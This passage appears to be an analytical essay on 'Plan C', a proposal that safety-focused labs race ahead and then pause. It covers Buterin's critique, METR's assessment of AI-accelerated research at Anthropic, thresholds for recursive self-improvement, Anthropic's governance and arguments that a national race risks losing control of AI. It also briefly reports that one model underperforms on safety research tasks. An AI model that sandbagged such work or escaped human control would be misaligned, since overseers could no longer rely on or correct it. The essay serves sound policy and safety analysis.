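Buterin replied to Alexander on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), where he claims only "medium confidence". He uses Alexander's earlier writing on ethics against the plan. In the 2010s Alexander urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right. Logical debate qualifies because in good conditions the side that is right has better evidence, while violence works equally well for everybody. Buterin links this to the old rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

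Plan C fails this test because any group can race for a lead, and almost every group believes that it is the good one. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expects several laboratories that call themselves safety-focused to race one another, each treating faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. The need to protect a lead would reward secrecy and make each laboratory trust fewer people.

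More racers also make leads shorter. Suppose that *n* developers would each reach dangerous AI at a random time within the same two years. The average gap between the first and the second is

24 / (n + 1) months

The leader's average lead over the second developer is eight months if there are two developers and four months if there are five. If the first two of the five paused together, what would matter is their lead over the third, and the first developer's lead over the third averages eight months. Alexander's plan therefore works much better if careful companies cooperate, and an agreement to do so is his second choice after a global pause. Buterin objects that companies learn from racing not to cooperate.

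He blames a change in the Bay Area's AI circles, which he thinks have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He compares Plan C to a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, that he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic". He writes that Alexander's plan is wise and careful in tone, but that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the people who consider themselves good build powerful AI before the people they consider bad do.

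That is unfair to Alexander's intentions, since he wants a pause and the nationalist doesn't, but it is a reasonable description of how the plan looks from Brazil or China. Until the final pause, people there would see an American company widening its lead and promising to behave well afterwards. According to EconoTimes, Buterin also complains that the leading laboratories' ideas for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and include no enforceable arrangement for anyone else.

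### Buterin's sympathy for open-weight developers

Under Plan C, open-weight developers would limit how long the leading closed companies could pause. In early December, the best open model was about three months behind the closed frontier. If the leading closed companies all paused, they would have roughly three months before anyone could download an equally capable model. To pause for a year, they would need governments to restrain open-weight developers, many of which are Chinese.

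Buterin draws the opposite conclusion. He sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and doesn't take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers". Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A company following Plan C would see this as taking away time it had meant to spend on safety, but for a country outside the trusted circle, distillation may be the only way to avoid depending on a few American firms.

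Both descriptions can be true of the same model. If the final months before superintelligence are as dangerous as Alexander thinks, a developer who copies the leader and publishes the result makes everyone less safe. Buterin's sympathy is easiest to defend if AI is an enormous but gradual change, like the industrial revolution. He presents this view as one of two main schools of thought. The other school fears that AI could destroy the world within three years, and he sees that fear as a reason to ask why the people who hold it are building AI at all.

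He suggests a "transparent sandbox" for people who worry more than he does about superintelligence and open weights. It would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no organisation held the whole set. This might make the model slow. If three countries each held a third of its layers, and data took a tenth of a second to travel between them, each token would take at least 0.3 seconds. But nobody could secretly run the model alone, whereas under Plan C the main thing outsiders have to take on trust is that nobody is doing so.

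### Alexander's answer

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin on X. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that people who have tried to bargain and failed should then press the better side to surrender. Similarly, he thinks both American parties behave badly but still supports the Democrats. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't want any country to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

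Ben Pace replies with cases in which the better side is also building something that could kill everyone. In one, drug cartels in Mexico prepare to overthrow the government. A citizen militia prepares to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too.

Alexander's examples are good arguments against giving up while an opponent carries on, but weaker arguments for seeking a commanding lead. Ukraine needs enough weapons to survive, and a nuclear power can deter an enemy without having more warheads. Keeping level would be enough in both cases, which is closer to the balance Verdon says he wants than to Plan C. Pace's militia example, however, depends on a legitimate government being able to stop both groups, while Alexander's argument is about what to do if no such authority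 acts.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The plan's first step requires a lead that can grow, and the most likely way to grow it is to use the leader's AI to speed up research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. Its researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training and staffing. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

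Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval for this estimate, 1.5–2.8, covers only errors in the models' scores. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other laboratories' models.

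METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which a company protecting a lead would want to avoid. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work but does receive access and free use of models from AI companies.

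Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × compute), so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
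3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, though the estimate is close to the result of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted parts.

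*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's doubling looks similar and came about a year later, so it may be the same one-off gain. METR found that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a one-off change in method can produce a lasting faster rate without AI speeding itself up any further.

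### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

A faster pace is not yet a runaway one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

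a + b × c > 1

Here *a* is the effect of existing methods on the discovery of new ones, *b* is the effect of better methods on AI's capability, and *c* is the effect of that capability on the discovery of methods. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total, *a* + *bc*, is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless people add staff or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and *c* rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress speeds up by itself.

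The economists estimate that crossing the threshold would require each extra point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the gain at roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% multiply it by 4. They published these estimates in September, before METR's report. They don't rule out crossing the threshold soon, because they found signs that the gain per point was increasing.

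Several shortages could keep the total below one. AI may write code quickly but lack the judgement to choose which experiments to run. Testing ideas still takes compute, and models need good data and large training runs. Electricity and capital may limit how many chips companies can add. In Brinsa's example, researchers might set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait for a training run.

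METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't compare it with the economists' list. If compute is the main limit, the owners of data centres will influence who leads, and Anthropic rents its chips, partly from competitors.

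### Whether faster research makes a lasting lead

If Anthropic moved at twice its rivals' speed for a year, a one-month lead would grow to 13 months of the rivals' work. Public models show no such growth. Open models' lag in December 2026 was about the same as their average before October 2025, when Anthropic's acceleration began. Open-model developers must have sped up too, or the lag would have grown. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use.

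Rivals can speed up because they also use AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of public models, which any competitor can use. A leader gains a private advantage only from models it keeps to itself. Most of the evidence on that advantage is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it is growing.

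Plan C can work only if competition fails to stop one group from getting far ahead. Accelerationists therefore have to choose between accepting that Plan C can work and arguing that competition erodes every lead, which would make the plan harmless but ineffective.

A short lead might be more useful than it sounds, which is probably the best argument for saving it. In Cotra's simple model, ten times the labour produces about 3.2 times the progress, so a one-month pause would yield about three months of safety research at the old pace. A company that had stopped training could also move its chips to safety experiments, and if that gave them four times the compute, progress would double to more than six months' worth.

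But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, which much of safety research lacks. The AI doing the research would also be one that people didn't yet trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

Recognising the right moment to pause is hard too. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it said a factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks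 it had already met. A company following Plan C would have to make a harder judgement of the same kind, with much more at stake.

### Who could overrule Anthropic

Suppose that the plan works and Anthropic is the leader. Fortune describes who would control it in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), based on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public:

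| Who | Power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | Trustees may not directly own company stock; the trust's power has no end date but can be amended |
| Seven co-founders | One share, held through their own company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Ends if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | Almost none | The founders can outvote all of them together |

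This arrangement helps Plan C because investors who wanted faster releases couldn't force the company to abandon a pause. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their financial reason to race, but they can give it away without losing their voting power.

The same protection keeps out people who might want more caution. The trust is the main check inside the company, and its strength depends partly on how hard it is to amend. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 and still lost, so a trust that faced united founders and staff might lose too. Customers, other developers and citizens of other countries have no vote. The American government has power over Anthropic, as it showed in June, but officials could use that power to take over the lead as easily as to restrain it.

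On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They range from safety researchers to accelerationists and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

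The thousand signatures show that many people outside the company don't accept it as the right holder of the lead, though they can't establish how safe the company is. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By Alexander's reasoning that decision was sensible, because a company that pauses alone gives up the lead. But it also means outsiders have to trust the company to pause later, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which is some evidence that it would pause.

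### When a democracy wins the race

Some people apply the same plan to countries, usually with the United States in the lead and China as the rival. They can reasonably argue that overwhelming power is safer with a country that has elections and courts than with one that doesn't.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such a race defeats its own purpose. A country would race for superintelligence because it expected a decisive military advantage. But an advantage that large would give rivals reason to attack before the leader gets it, and haste makes losing control of the AI more likely. The winning government would also gain the same advantage over its own people, since an AI that could defeat China's army could probably defeat any American who resisted a president's orders.

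The race could do damage before anyone wins it. A government in a race has reasons to keep its best models secret, limit the work to a small group and treat critics as a danger to security. Congress and the courts can't easily check a programme they know little about.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy. That is some reassurance, but a nuclear bomb is of little use for governing a city, and thousands of people had to cooperate to build and deliver one. AI could watch people and enforce orders, with far fewer people in a position to refuse.

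Winning alone therefore carries a risk that the usual picture of a race leaves out. In the game between two laboratories, slowing together was worth 3 to each side and racing alone was worth 4. Suppose two countries play the same game, and a country that wins alone has a probability *q* of losing control of the AI or of its own democracy, an outcome worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 if *q* is above 25%. Each country would then prefer to slow down if it were confident that the other would too, but would still race if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. A country that believed it was in one would gain more from ways to verify what its rival was doing than from a slightly longer lead.
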